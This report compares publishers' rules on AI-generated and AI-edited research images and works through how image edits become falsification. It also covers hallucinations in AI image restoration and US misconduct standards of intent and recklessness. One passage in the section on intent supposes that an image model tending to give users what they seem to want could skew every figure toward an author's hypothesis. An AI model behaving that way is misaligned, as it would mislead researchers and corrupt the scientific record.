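The JAMA Network's August 2026 update is broadly similar. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary on a rheumatology news site, reports that authors may not submit clinical images, illustrations, video or audio that AI has created or manipulated, unless the AI was part of a formally disclosed research method. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), a notice from a US standards organisation, adds that the journals explain why they prohibit certain uses and provide a table of acceptable ones.

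The exception for research methods would let a radiologist publish a scan on which an AI model had outlined a tumour, if the study was testing that model and the authors described it. The exception would not cover sharpening the same scan with a chatbot to make the tumour easier to see.

JAMA is more permissive than Elsevier about small adjustments. It lets authors change brightness or contrast uniformly, or replace a background with a solid colour, as long as they disclose the software and its version and keep the original. Both changes appear in its rules on AI, so JAMA apparently cares more about how an edit changes the picture than about which program makes it. The allowance for plain backgrounds is sensible, because readers can see that a flat blue background behind a swollen hand has been added, whereas they would assume that a realistic bedsheet generated by a model was in the original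 photograph.

The ban seems to cover explanatory drawings too, since Manusights' *JAMA AI Policy* lists illustrations alongside clinical images. JAMA allows authors to use AI to visualise results if they give the details in the figure's legend. When authors have to report AI use in the acknowledgements, they must give the software's name, version and maker, the dates of use, and a description of what it did.

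NEJM relies more on disclosure. Manusights' *NEJM AI Policy* reports that authors must disclose AI used "at any stage of image processing" and that editors can ask for the original, unprocessed files at any time. The journal lists no specific penalties for breaking its AI rules, and Manusights' comparison of leading journals describes AI images as "not explicitly addressed" at NEJM. *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research*, by Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, reports that after the retraction over the redrawn ruler, NEJM's editors reminded authors that they must disclose AI use and changes to images. Monnerat concluded that the problem is undisclosed or poorly documented AI, not AI as such.

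If the authors had disclosed on submission that they used AI to move the ruler, NEJM's editors could have considered whether to accept the picture. But disclosure would not have been enough at the JAMA Network or an Elsevier journal, because moving the ruler altered a patient image and was not a research method.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In 2024 the committee advised authors who used AI to generate figures to say so in the methods section, as The Publication Plan's *ICMJE recommendations update 2024* (2024) reported. In January 2026 the committee expanded its advice into a new section on AI and revised its section on misconduct (ICMJE, 2026).

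The ICMJE does not ban AI images, but its *Use of AI by Authors* tells journals to require authors to disclose AI tools, including "image creators", in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors must also be able to say that AI-generated images contain no plagiarism. This is hard to promise, since an author usually can't know which pictures a model was trained on.

### Springer Nature and PLOS

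In August 2026 Springer Nature introduced a traffic-light system for AI use, set out in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026). It says it governs AI "according to risk level, not by tool type". Green uses, such as polishing the language, are low-risk and permitted. Amber uses, such as looking for patterns in data, need human checking and disclosure. Red uses, such as fabricating data or results and creating "photorealistic images (deepfakes)", are forbidden.

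Springer Nature's rules on images don't really follow that principle. In *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, the publisher answers "Generally no" when asked whether it allows generative AI images. The answer covers photographs, scientific diagrams, drawings and cartoons, so the ban is based on the type of tool used. A simple AI diagram of a cell membrane, checked by the author and labelled, would seem to belong in green or amber, but Springer Nature would normally refuse it. The publisher mentions copyright law in the same answer, and its earlier policy gave unresolved legal questions as the reason.

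The earlier policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sets out three exceptions. The publisher accepts images from agencies it has contracts with, images in articles specifically about AI, and images from tools developed with scientific data that others can attribute and check. Authors must label any such image as AI-generated within the image itself. The exception for specialised tools could matter a great deal as more of them appear, but the publisher doesn't say how authors should prove that a model's training data are verifiable.

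Springer Nature's image policy doesn't cover tables, flow charts or simple graphs. Authors may ask AI to recommend a chart type or adjust fonts and colours, provided the data stay the same. The publisher prohibits using AI to directly generate or manipulate experimental images unless it explicitly approves. It allows changes to brightness or contrast that don't obscure the original information. Authors who enhance an image with a non-generative AI tool should say so in the caption, and editors then decide case by case.

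PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals including *PLOS ONE*, is the most permissive of these publishers. It updated its AI rules and gathered them in one place in 2026, according to its *Research integrity* page. Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, a summary from an editing company, says that authors must name the tool, describe how they used it and checked its output, and specify which parts of the paper it affected. Manusights' *PLOS Medicine AI Policy* adds that if authors use AI in a figure, they must disclose it in the figure's legend.

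PLOS's firm limit is on deception, and Manusights' *PLOS ONE AI Policy* quotes its rule that using AI to fabricate or misrepresent primary research data is "a breach of publication ethics". An author who covered a speck of dust with generative fill and said so in the legend might therefore comply with PLOS's rule, because the image wouldn't misrepresent anything, but would break Elsevier's.

### The rules side by side

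The table uses "primary" for primary research images.

| Publisher | Kind of image | AI allowed? | Disclosure | Exceptions | Word "misconduct" used for AI breaches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* journals | Explanatory | No | At submission, when seeking an exception | Editor's permission | Only in the January 2023 rule |
| *Science* journals | Data visualisation | Editing and formatting | Acknowledgements | None listed | Only in the January 2023 rule |
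| *Science* journals | Primary | No | At submission, when seeking an exception | Editor's permission, for example in papers about AI | Only in the January 2023 rule |
| Elsevier | Explanatory | Yes | Caption and AI statement | None listed | No |
| Elsevier | Data visualisation | Yes, if reproducibly derived from the data | Methods | None listed | No |
| Elsevier | Primary | No | Methods, if the exception applies | AI as part of the research method | No |
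| Elsevier | Graphical abstract | Not with general-purpose generators | Caption | Dedicated illustration tools | No |
| JAMA Network | Clinical images and illustrations | No | Methods, if AI was part of the research | Disclosed research methods; uniform brightness or contrast changes; plain backgrounds | None reported |
| JAMA Network | Data visualisation | Yes | Figure legend | None listed | None reported |
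| Springer Nature | Explanatory | Generally no | Label within the image | Contracted agencies; articles about AI; tools with checkable scientific data | No |
| Springer Nature | Flow charts and simple graphs | Outside the image ban | AI declaration | None listed | No |
| Springer Nature | Primary | No | Caption, for non-generative tools | Publisher's approval; brightness or contrast changes that hide nothing | No |
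| NEJM | All | No explicit ban reported | Cover letter and paper | None listed | None reported |
| PLOS | All | Yes, unless it misrepresents primary data | Figure legend | None listed | No; "breach of publication ethics" |
| ICMJE (advice to journals) | All | No ban | Cover letter and paper | None listed | Yes, in some circumstances |

Individual journals can be stricter than their publisher. Dementia Researcher reports that *Cell Reports*, published by Elsevier's Cell Press, prohibits all AI-created graphical abstracts and restricts AI in data visualisations.

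### When a breach counts as misconduct

The publishers with the most detailed rules mostly avoid the word "misconduct". An important exception is ICMJE, which says that failing to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances" and refers editors to its general rules for such cases. Those rules, in ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct*, count "deceptive manipulation of images" as falsification of data.

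The committee doesn't say which circumstances it has in mind. The sensible reading is that hiding an AI edit is misconduct when the edit deceives readers about the data, and that an editor can publish a correction for a diagram whose AI use wasn't declared. ICMJE supports this reading when it says that the practices it lists "are not equivalent" and that each situation needs individual assessment. Its idea of misconduct is also broader than the federal one. For instance, it includes deliberately hiding a financial relationship, which the federal definition does not mention. An author could therefore commit misconduct in ICMJE's sense without giving ORI grounds for a finding.

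JMIR Publications says that submitting a manuscript written largely or entirely by generative AI, without proper disclosure, "constitutes academic misconduct", but it has no separate rule of this kind for images.

These policies also matter to university committees, which must decide whether a researcher departed significantly from accepted practice. They are strong evidence that inventing observations with AI is such a departure, since none of these publishers allows an AI-generated micrograph to be presented as a real one. The evidence is weaker for AI edits to a real micrograph. Elsevier, Springer Nature and the JAMA Network forbid most such edits, but with different exceptions, while the PLOS and NEJM rules appear to depend on disclosure and on whether the image misleads. The publishers contradict each other on explanatory images. Elsevier lets authors publish an AI-drawn diagram with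 a caption, so a committee could hardly call one a significant departure from accepted practice.

### Moving a paper between journals

Differences between journals' rules become a practical problem when a rejected paper goes on to another journal, as most do. Suppose a cancer researcher submits a paper to *PLOS ONE* with three figures: an AI-drawn picture of a drug entering a cell, a survival curve whose plotting script a chatbot has restyled, and a micrograph whose background an AI tool has smoothed. The legends disclose all three uses of AI. The paper may comply with the journal's rules if the smoothing changed nothing that matters.

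When *PLOS ONE* rejects the paper, the researcher tries an Elsevier journal. The drawing can stay, but the caption has to include the tool's version and the article needs a separate AI statement. The information about the survival curve has to go in the methods section. Unless the smoothing was part of the research method, the researcher must remove the smoothed micrograph and remake the figure from the raw image.

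If the researcher then submits the paper to Springer Nature, the curve should be acceptable, but the drawing probably won't be. They would have to redraw it without generative AI or show that an exception applies. At *Science*, an editor would have to approve the drawing, and the researcher would have to move the disclosure for the curve to the acknowledgements.

An author who notices these differences can follow the rules without much difficulty. But a tired author, submitting to a third journal that forbids the image, may delete the words "made with AI" from the caption instead of replacing the picture. A use that the first journal accepted is then a concealed breach at the third, and under ICMJE's advice an editor might treat the concealment as misconduct. RheumNow reports that disclosure rates are very low and that some authors keep quiet because they fear biased reviews.

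Good records make honest resubmission easier. Elsevier advises authors to save their prompts, the AI's output and the name of the model they used. The JAMA Network requires them to keep unedited originals, and JMIR Publications asks for complete transcripts. An author who has the raw image and the plotting script can reassemble the evidence to meet any of these policies and redraw the diagram if necessary.

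## Where image editing ends and fabrication begins

Microscope cameras often record more shades of grey than a screen can display, so researchers usually have to adjust an image before anyone can look at it. Editing is therefore acceptable as long as the image remains a true record of the specimen, and biologists had worked out rules for judging that long before generative AI.

### The rules of 2004

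In 2004 Mike Rossner of the *Journal of Cell Biology* and the cell biologist Kenneth Yamada explained the journal's rules for digital images. Authors may change brightness, contrast or colour balance only if the change applies to the whole image and no information in the original disappears. They may not add, remove, move, hide or strengthen any single feature. They must disclose in the figure legend any non-linear change, which alters dark and light areas by different proportions. They should also keep the original file and a record of the instrument's settings.

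The rule about single features protects information that the author may not have noticed. For example, an author might delete an unexpected band from a western blot, believing it is dirt. Another scientist might have recognised it as a second form of the protein.

Strengthening a real feature can also mislead. In electron microscopy, researchers can mark a protein with tiny gold particles that appear as dark dots. If someone colours in the faint dots by hand, every dot still represents a real particle, but readers can no longer tell how weak the signal was.

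Rossner and Yamada thought creating a result was worse than making weak data look better, but they called any breach of the rules a form of misconduct, even one that left the interpretation unchanged. The federal definition is narrower because it requires an inaccurate record and a significant departure from accepted practice.

They also warned authors not to enlarge an image by adding pixels, because the computer would have to make up data. Taken literally, that reason would also rule out some ordinary editing. *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses* (Schmied, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) allows authors to rotate a micrograph but points out that any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees changes the pixel values. The software has to estimate each new pixel from its neighbours (interpolation). If a new pixel falls halfway between one of 200 and one of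 50, the software might make it 125, a value the camera never recorded.

Editing an image can create new pixel values without inventing data. Nobody considers rotating an image fabrication, for example, because the new values depend only on measured values nearby and anyone can recalculate them. Schmied and colleagues simply advise researchers to measure brightness before they rotate the image.

### A worked example with two bands

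Suppose a blot compares the amount of a protein in two samples. On a scale from 0 to 255, where higher is darker, the first band measures 200, the second 100 and the bare membrane around them 50. Researchers subtract the background before they compare bands, because the membrane adds to every reading. That leaves 150 for the first band and 50 for the second, a ratio of 3.

The author now increases the contrast by applying the formula *y* = 1.25*x* − 50 to every pixel, where *x* is the old value and *y* the new one. The bands become 200 and 75, and the background 12.5. The bands are 187.5 and 62.5 above the background, so the ratio is still 3. The ratio stays the same for any formula of the form *y* = *ax* + *b*, as long as every new value stays within the scale, because subtracting the background removes *b* and dividing one band by the other removes *a*.

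The blot does look different, with a cleaner membrane and a fainter second band. Readers might overestimate the difference between the samples if they judge by eye, but measuring the bands will give them the right answer.

Increasing contrast too much destroys information, even when the author applies the same formula to the whole image. With *y* = 2*x* − 150, the bands become 250 and 50, so their ratio rises to 5. The background should become −50, but this kind of image file can't store negative numbers, so the software records 0. A faint third band with a value of 70 would also be recorded as 0, making it indistinguishable from the background. The 2004 rules therefore did not allow all whole-image adjustments.

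A non-linear change alters the ratio even when no value goes off the scale. A common example is a gamma adjustment, such as *y* = 255(*x*/255)^0.5, which raises low values more than high ones. It turns 200, 100 and 50 into about 226, 160 and 113. The bands are now about 113 and 47 above the background, so the ratio falls to about 2.4. Such changes can help readers see faint structures, but they distort comparisons of amount. If the author discloses the formula, readers can recover the original values with *x* = *y*²/255, apart from small rounding errors.

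Now suppose the author asks an image model to sharpen the second band. No formula ties the model's new pixels to the measured value of 100. The band could come out at 60, 100 or 150. At 60 the ratio is 15, and at 150 it is 1.5. A reader who knows the exact prompt still can't work back to the original. Even if the band came out at 100, nobody could confirm that value without the raw image.

| Change | First band | Second band | Background | Ratio after subtracting background |
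|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw image) | 200 | 100 | 50 | 3 |
| Uniform, *y* = 1.25*x* − 50 | 200 | 75 | 12.5 | 3 |
| Excessive contrast, *y* = 2*x* − 150 | 250 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Non-linear, *y* = 255(*x*/255)^0.5 | 226 | 160 | 113 | 2.4 |
| Generative edit of the second band, one possible result | 200 | 150 | 50 | 1.5 |

### How learned image restoration works

Many laboratories train an AI model on microscope images or scans, then use it to remove noise or blur from new ones. This falls somewhere between applying a formula to an image and inventing part of it.

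Researchers often have a good reason to remove noise from their images with software. Buhn, Adunur and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration* that the light that makes fluorescent molecules glow can damage living cells. Researchers can use less light or shorter exposures, but the images are then noisy. If software can remove the noise, they can watch a cell for longer without harming it.

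*Image Restoration*, a chapter by Li, Zhu and colleagues in an online guide to AI in microscopy, describes a recorded image as the specimen blurred by the microscope, with noise added. Restoration is an attempt to work backwards from the recorded image to the specimen.

To train a model to remove noise, researchers can photograph the same cells twice, with a short exposure for a noisy picture and a long one for a clean picture. The model learns to turn the noisy picture into the clean one. When clean pictures are hard to get, researchers can use Noise2Void, which hides individual pixels in a noisy image and trains the model to predict them from their neighbours. The neighbours give clues about real structures, which usually extend over several pixels, but not about random noise, so the model learns to leave the noise out.

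Super-resolution goes further by using a model to predict how a new, blurry image would have looked through a sharper microscope. Researchers train the model on pairs of images, one from an ordinary microscope and one from the sharper instrument. Li and colleagues warn that the result is "a prediction at best", since the model cannot recover detail that the original image does not contain.

Restoration tools base every part of their output on a measurement, so if a cell had been somewhere else in the specimen, it would also be somewhere else in the restored image. Inpainting, by contrast, erases a region and fills it with something plausible. But the finest details in a restored image may come more from the training images than from the specimen.

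### Why restored images can contain false detail

A better model would not completely solve this problem. Suppose a blurry image records only the average of two neighbouring points, 125. The points might have been 200 and 50, or 50 and 200, or both 125. A model trained on images with sharp edges will probably draw an edge, and it may put the dark side on the left when it was on the right, because both versions fit the measurement equally well.

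Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turn this idea into a mathematical theory of "hallucinations", the term researchers use for false but realistic detail. For any measurement, they consider all the realistic images that could have produced it, allowing for noise. The more these images differ, the larger the false detail a model can insert while still agreeing with the measurement.

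Iagaru and colleagues also prove that some small false details are unavoidable under certain conditions. One is that the model is very stable, so its output barely changes when the noise changes. Another is that it produces a narrow range of answers that all fit the measurement. When several answers are possible, a model that always gives nearly the same one must sometimes be wrong, even though both properties seem desirable.

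In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration measured such errors. They shrank 188 CT images from one patient by a factor of four and had SRGAN, a model trained on images from other patients, restore them to full size. They then compared the restored images with the originals in 12,032 small patches and flagged any patch whose medium-sized details no longer matched.

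They flagged 3.7% of patches in smooth-looking images like those in SRGAN's training set, and 6.5% in a sharper type of image that it had not seen. The 3.7% rate amounts to more than two patches per image. In one case the model drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and in another it made fat look like air, which radiologists are trained to look for where it shouldn't be.

A more advanced model had slightly higher rates, 4.2% and 7.5%, although it did better on PSNR and SSIM, the two standard measures of image accuracy. Both are usually averaged over a whole image, so a small false structure barely affects them. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that the higher rates may partly reflect false alarms.

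They also tested a model that was trained on scans of adults and reconstructed children's brain scans from a third of the usual MRI data. They flagged 43 of 196 patches (21.9%), but this result came from only four images.

These percentages count lost detail as well as invented detail. When the team enlarged the CT images by ordinary interpolation, without AI, they flagged 37% to 39% of patches because the images were blurred. The AI models therefore made far fewer errors overall. However, their errors are more dangerous in one respect, because readers can see that a blurred image is missing detail but can mistake a false loop of bowel for real anatomy.

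A hospital study cited by Iagaru and colleagues found a similar contrast in faster, AI-assisted MRI scans. Image quality matched or exceeded that of the standard method in 95.7% of these scans, but 84.8% had new artefacts, some of which could have been mistaken for signs of disease.

Microscope images have the same problem. In *DeBCR*, researchers tested several models on blurry pictures of bacteria for which they also had sharper images, and five of the models introduced false patterns. The team's own model, also called DeBCR, was one of the two that did best, so other groups should repeat the comparison. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) studied images of galaxies and everyday scenes and found that models with similar accuracy could produce different amounts of false detail. An author therefore cannot defend a restored image just by citing the model's accuracy score.

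How closely an AI-denoised image matches the specimen depends heavily on how noisy the original was. Buhn and colleagues compared five noise-removal models on 17,568 pairs of noisy and clean image sections. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical to the clean image, the best model scored 0.68 for the protein fibres that give cells their shape, but only 0.18 for a slice of earthworm. The earthworm image was an extreme case because its exposure was 600 times shorter than that of the clean version. A paper that says only that AI was used to remove noise can therefore contain either a modestly improved image or one that hardly resembles the specimen.

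### Checking a restored image

The most direct check is to restore images for which the researchers also have good originals, kept out of the training data, and compare the results with those originals. These test images should show the same kind of specimen under the same conditions as the images in the study. *DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae* describes a model trained to restore the tiny folds inside mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and warns that the model might give invalid results on anything else.

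The DeepCristae team also trained ten versions of their network on different data and found that the versions largely agreed. This test is useful because disagreement is a clear sign of guesswork. According to the *Image Restoration* guide, when researchers trained the same type of network several times to clean up pictures of fly wings, the versions gave obviously different answers. But agreement doesn't prove that an image is right, since ten networks that learned from similar pictures may all make the same mistake.

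*No-Reference Hallucination Assessment for AI-Reconstructed Fluorescence Microscopy Image* proposes another check, which needs no clean original. It adds the blur and noise back to the restored image and compares the result with the image the microscope took. If the two differ, the model has probably added or removed something. But the check cannot catch a false detail that disappears when the image is blurred again. For example, the model could swap light and dark in the two points that averaged 125 and still pass.

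When a conclusion depends on a fine detail, researchers should confirm it with another technique or a repeat experiment. They should also process all the images they compare in the same way, since using a model to clean only the images of the treated sample could create a difference between the groups. Schmied and colleagues recommend naming the restoration method in the methods section, and also in the figure legend if readers need it to understand the image. They want both the original and published versions to be available, but accept that some microscopes produce too much data to keep.

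The original image may itself be processed, because several manufacturers now build restoration into their microscopes' software. A researcher could hand over the first file the instrument saved without realising that the software had already changed it. Laboratories should find out what their software does and save an unrestored version if they can.

Virtual staining is also hard to classify as editing or fabrication. Pathologists normally dye a slice of tissue to make its structures visible. In virtual staining, an AI model predicts how an undyed slice would look with the dyes, based on the faint light that the tissue gives off naturally. The model generates the colours, but the picture still depends on a real specimen. The method can also produce false structures, and *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (2024) describes software that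 looks for them without needing a dyed slice for comparison.

A paper that labels such an image a virtual stain describes its origin accurately. Calling it an ordinary stained slide misdescribes the experiment, even if every cell is in the right place. So does presenting an AI-sharpened image as one from a sharper microscope.

### Code that draws a plot, or a picture of a plot

Researchers can use AI to make a chart in two ways. If they ask a chatbot for a plotting script, the script reads the dataset and calculates where every point goes. For example, if an axis from 0 to 4 is 400 pixels tall, a value of 3 produces a bar 300 pixels tall. If they ask an image model to draw the chart, the model predicts what such a chart would look like. The bar might come out at 280 or 310 pixels, and the error bars might correspond to nothing in the data.

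The first method can still go wrong, because a script may leave out missing values or use the wrong column and still produce a chart that looks normal. Auslander advises researchers to treat AI-written code like a contribution from an anonymous stranger, checking every line and running it on inputs for which they know the right answer. For example, an author could give the script the values 1, 2 and 3 and confirm that the bars have the right heights.

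Some chatbots can make a chart either by running a script or by generating the image directly, and a user who sees only the finished picture may not know which method the chatbot used. It is safest to ask for the script, save it and run it again on the original data.

### Four tests for an edited image

These examples suggest four questions to ask about a figure.

1. Do the pixels come from the specimen, or from the dataset in the case of a plot?
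2. Can somebody else repeat the step from the raw image or data?
3. Could the change affect a conclusion that a reader draws?
4. Have the authors disclosed it clearly enough for readers to allow for it?

One way to apply the first question is to imagine a different specimen. If the second band on the blot had been twice as dark, it would also have looked darker after a uniform change of contrast. But a band that a model generated from scratch might look the same regardless of how much protein the specimen contained.

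Repeatability lets others check how an image was made, but it does not show that the image is accurate. Someone who saves an image generator, its prompt and its random starting point may be able to produce the same fake micrograph every time.

The question about conclusions has to cover more than the paper's main claim, because other scientists use images for purposes the authors did not foresee. Disclosure helps most when it lets readers discount or reverse the change, as they can with a gamma adjustment if they know the formula.

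The table applies these questions to seven uses of AI, with the brightness change split into two versions. It assumes the authors have changed nothing else.

| Use of AI | From the specimen or data? | Repeatable? | Could it change a conclusion? | Disclosure needed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness change by one formula | Yes | Yes | Only if detail goes off the scale | Software and settings | Acceptable |
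| Brightness change by redrawing the picture | Uncertain throughout | Usually not | Yes | Cannot repair it | Use the raw image instead |
| Ruler moved by a model that redraws it | Not the ruler | Usually not | Yes, about size | Cannot restore the scale | Unacceptable; print the original |
| Background cleaned with generative fill | Not the filled area | Usually not | Yes, if the area held a faint signal | Marked area and raw image | Avoid; minor if only dust is gone |
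| Super-resolution | Partly | Yes, if the model is saved | Yes, if it rests on fine detail | Method, checks and original | Acceptable if validated; weak as sole evidence |
| Plot from AI-written code | Yes | Yes | Only if the code is wrong or selective | Script and methods | Acceptable |
| Schematic drawing | Not applicable | Not needed | Not about the results | Caption | Acceptable if accurate |
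| Synthetic micrograph labelled as synthetic | No | Sometimes | Not if the label is clear | Label inside the image | Acceptable as an example, never as a result |

The moved ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine* report is the most instructive case because the request was so innocent. Moving the ruler in a conventional editor would still have broken the 2004 rule against moving a feature, but readers could have measured with it if the authors had kept its size and disclosed the move.

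The synthetic micrograph, by contrast, fails the first test completely. It can still be useful in teaching or in a study of image generators, because it misleads nobody as long as it stays labeled as synthetic. People often copy figures into slides without their captions, so the label should be inside the image.

The tests also help apply the federal definition. An edit becomes falsification or fabrication when the image no longer accurately represents what the researchers observed. Which of the two it is matters little in practice, and some edits, such as an extra band painted on a real blot, could count as either.

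### Rules about the tool and rules about the effect

Publishers can forbid AI tools or harmful changes to images, and most do some of both. The two kinds of rule often lead to the same result. Both forbid presenting a generated micrograph as a real one, and both usually allow an AI-written script that plots the data correctly. The results differ mainly for harmless edits made with AI and harmful edits made without it.

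Brightness adjustment is the clearest example of the difference between a rule about the tool and a rule about its effect. In *Generative AI policies for journals*, Elsevier tells authors not to use AI to adjust the brightness of primary research images. But applying *y* = 1.25*x* − 50 to each pixel value *x* produces the same image in any program. If an AI tool has applied only that formula, a rule about the effect is better because it would allow the edit.

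It is hard to know whether the tool also redrew the picture. An author who has the raw file can check by lining up the two images and plotting each pixel's new value against its old one. A uniform change puts all the points on one straight line, and a gamma adjustment puts them on one smooth curve. If the model has redrawn anything, some points will be scattered away from the line or curve. File compression also causes a little scatter, so small deviations are not proof of a problem.

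Medical scans provide the best evidence against judging images only by the tool used. Kc and colleagues also reconstructed the four brain scans with a conventional method that uses no training data and instead assumes, roughly, that images consist of smooth areas separated by sharp edges. They flagged 42 of 196 patches from this method and 43 from the AI model. A ban on AI would have excluded only the AI model's images, although the error rates were practically the same.

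Publishers' older rules against adding or removing features are mostly about an edit's effect on the image, so they cover both Photoshop's clone tool and generative fill. But rules about effects have a serious weakness, because the author decides what matters and the editor sees only the edited version. Journals are therefore right to bar general-purpose image models from primary research images by default. An author loses very little by adjusting brightness in ordinary software instead, and readers gain some assurance that nothing else has changed.

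The 2004 rules avoid much of this difficulty because they depend on what happens to the pixels. An editor with the raw image can check whether one formula explains the whole change, without identifying the software or guessing what the author thought was important. Learned restoration fails that check even when it is legitimate, so it needs its own validation and disclosure requirements.

Restricting tools is a reasonable precaution when a journal is deciding whether to print a figure, but the effect on the research record is a better test of whether someone has falsified data, and it is also the test in the federal definition. If an author admits to brightening a micrograph with a chatbot, the editor can reject the figure under the journal's rule, ask for the raw image and compare the two. If the same linear adjustment accounts for the change in every pixel, the author has broken a rule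 about software but the data are intact.

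## Intent, recklessness and changes made by the tool

A journal with a flat ban on AI images only has to show that the author used the tool. To find research misconduct, a university must also decide what the author knew or intended, and the same false picture can lead to a ten-year ban or a short correction depending on what it decides. People who favour the existing definitions see this requirement as necessary protection for scientists who make mistakes. Those who favour a ban can reply that generative tools give every author the believable excuse that the software did it and nobody noticed.

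### What the three states of mind mean

The 2005 version of the Public Health Service regulation required intent, knowledge or recklessness but didn't define them. HHS added definitions in the 2024 version. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) explained how to apply them in its guidance of May 2026:

- To act *intentionally* is to act "with the aim of carrying out the act".
- To act *knowingly* is to act "with awareness of the act".
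- To act *recklessly* is to propose, perform or review research, or report its results, "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism".

The regulation's wording leaves some doubt about whether the author must be aware only of using the AI tool or also of making up data or making the record inaccurate. The second reading is better because the regulation requires the misconduct itself to be intentional, knowing or reckless. An author who asks a chatbot to brighten a micrograph and doesn't realise that it has redrawn the cells has not knowingly falsified anything, despite knowingly using AI.

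Not knowing the rules is a weaker excuse than not knowing how the image was changed, because none of the definitions mentions awareness of a policy. Someone who deliberately deletes an inconvenient band can't escape a finding of misconduct by saying that they never read the journal's instructions.

ORI suggests that committees look for evidence of intent in emails from the time, interviews with witnesses and successive versions of a figure. Image manipulation may itself point to intent, because somebody had to carry it out. The evidence looks stronger if the false results all support the author's hypothesis, or if the author had a motive, such as a referee's request for a missing experiment.

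Generative tools make some of this evidence harder to interpret. Removing a band by hand takes several deliberate steps, whereas a vague request to "clean up" a blot might remove it by accident. The direction of the errors is also weaker evidence of intent. If an author makes independent mistakes in ten figures, each as likely to hurt the hypothesis as to help it, the chance that all ten help is 1 in 1,024. A committee could reasonably rule out coincidence. But if a model tends to give users what they seem to want, as Auslander warned, it could alter all ten figures in the hypothesis's favor without the author intending it, and the committee would need to see the prompts.

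### Why recklessness matters more with AI

ORI says three things together may support a finding of recklessness: the person took part in research or reported its results, knew of a risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and was indifferent to it. A departure from accepted practice is not enough by itself. Showing that the person should have been more careful is also not enough, unless they knew of the risk "under the particular circumstances". Missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed is negligence, which isn't misconduct.

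Resnik and Hosseini observe that only "a few cases" have led to findings based on recklessness alone. Federal misconduct findings of any kind are uncommon. The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* (2025) puts the usual number at about ten a year, and the drop to two coincided with staffing cuts and leadership changes at ORI. Committees therefore have very few earlier decisions on recklessness to draw on.

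When faking an image meant copying and pasting, the person who moved a band to another lane normally knew that they had moved it, so the argument was about whether they meant to mislead. With AI, the typical excuse is that the author didn't check the tool's output. Failing to check may be reckless or only negligent, and committees will have to apply a category they have rarely used to many of these cases.

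Resnik and Hosseini think failing to check is reckless because the tools' faults are so well known. ORI's test looks harder to meet, since a particular scientist may not know about a risk that is well known among scientists. The difference is probably small for chatbots. A researcher who claimed in late 2026 never to have heard that chatbots make things up would be hard to believe, and a committee could infer knowledge from their training or messages. The difference is larger for images, because a researcher may know that chatbots invent references but not that a button marked "sharpen" can add part of a cell that was not in the original.

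ORI says a committee may find that someone acted both intentionally and knowingly, but if it finds recklessness, it can't find intent or knowledge as well. Suppose the evidence is thin, and the committee thinks there is a 40% chance that the author knew a figure was false, a 35% chance that they were reckless and a 25% chance that they were innocent. Misconduct is three times as likely as innocence, but neither knowledge nor recklessness is more likely than not. ORI does not explain what the committee should do in this case. It would probably have to look for more evidence or risk making no finding against someone who is likely guilty.

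People who never touched an image can also be found reckless. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a law firm's alert to clients, quotes a 2018 decision, *ORI v. Kreipke*, under which an author or lead researcher can be liable for recklessly permitting false material. Under the current definition of recklessness, which came later, the head of a laboratory would have to have known of the risk. That would protect someone who trusted a reliable colleague's blot, but not someone who ignored a student's warning that the colleague was generating blots.

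### Cameras that change the picture

An author can end up with an altered image without asking for one. Scientists often photograph a dish of bacteria, a wound or a dissected tumour with a phone, and the phone processes the picture before saving it. According to the University of Arizona, ORI warns researchers in its August 2026 guidance that smartphone cameras may process images automatically.

Phones have combined and adjusted exposures for well over a decade, but some newer features go further. Digital Camera World's *With AI taking over phone cameras* describes one on the Samsung Galaxy S26 that "predicts detail rather than capturing it". If a phone adds texture to the edge of a bacterial colony, the first saved file already contains the false detail, so an editor who compares that file with the published figure will find no difference.

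The usual advice to keep the raw image therefore doesn't fully protect readers or researchers. Laboratories could use a scientific camera for any picture they intend to publish. If they use a phone, they could turn off its enhancements and save an unprocessed version where the phone allows it.

### Who has to prove an honest mistake

The University of Arizona also tells its researchers that, under ORI's guidance, anyone whose data a generative tool has changed "bears the burden of proving it was honest error". The institution still has to prove misconduct, including the researcher's state of mind.

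Suppose the evidence is evenly split between an accident caused by a phone and a deliberate edit. The researcher hasn't proved an honest error, because an error hasn't been shown to be more likely than not. But the institution hasn't proved intent either, so it should make no finding of misconduct. Ankura likewise reads ORI's AI guidance as leaving the burden of proving misconduct on institutions and HHS.

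The researcher's burden matters most when they offer no evidence. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) doesn't require institutions to disprove an honest mistake if nobody has produced any evidence of one, but it does require them to consider any such evidence, whoever supplied it. A researcher who only claims that their phone must have altered an image is therefore in a much weaker position than one who also provides the phone as evidence.

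Asking the researcher for evidence seems fair up to a point. They chose the tool and usually control the files, while the university may not know which phone took the picture. But mistakes caused by automatic alteration leave little evidence. The researcher may never have seen an unaltered version or known that the software was making changes, and the manufacturer may have replaced the software since.

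The burden is fair if committees accept a plausible explanation backed by ordinary records and don't require proof of exactly what happened inside the software. For a phone picture, the best records are the other photographs from the same session and the first saved file, with the time and the phone's model and software version. If no unaltered original exists, the researcher can test the phone by photographing a printed grid with the same settings. If the phone adds false lines to the grid, an accident becomes much more believable. The test is less useful if the phone has had a software update since the original photograph.

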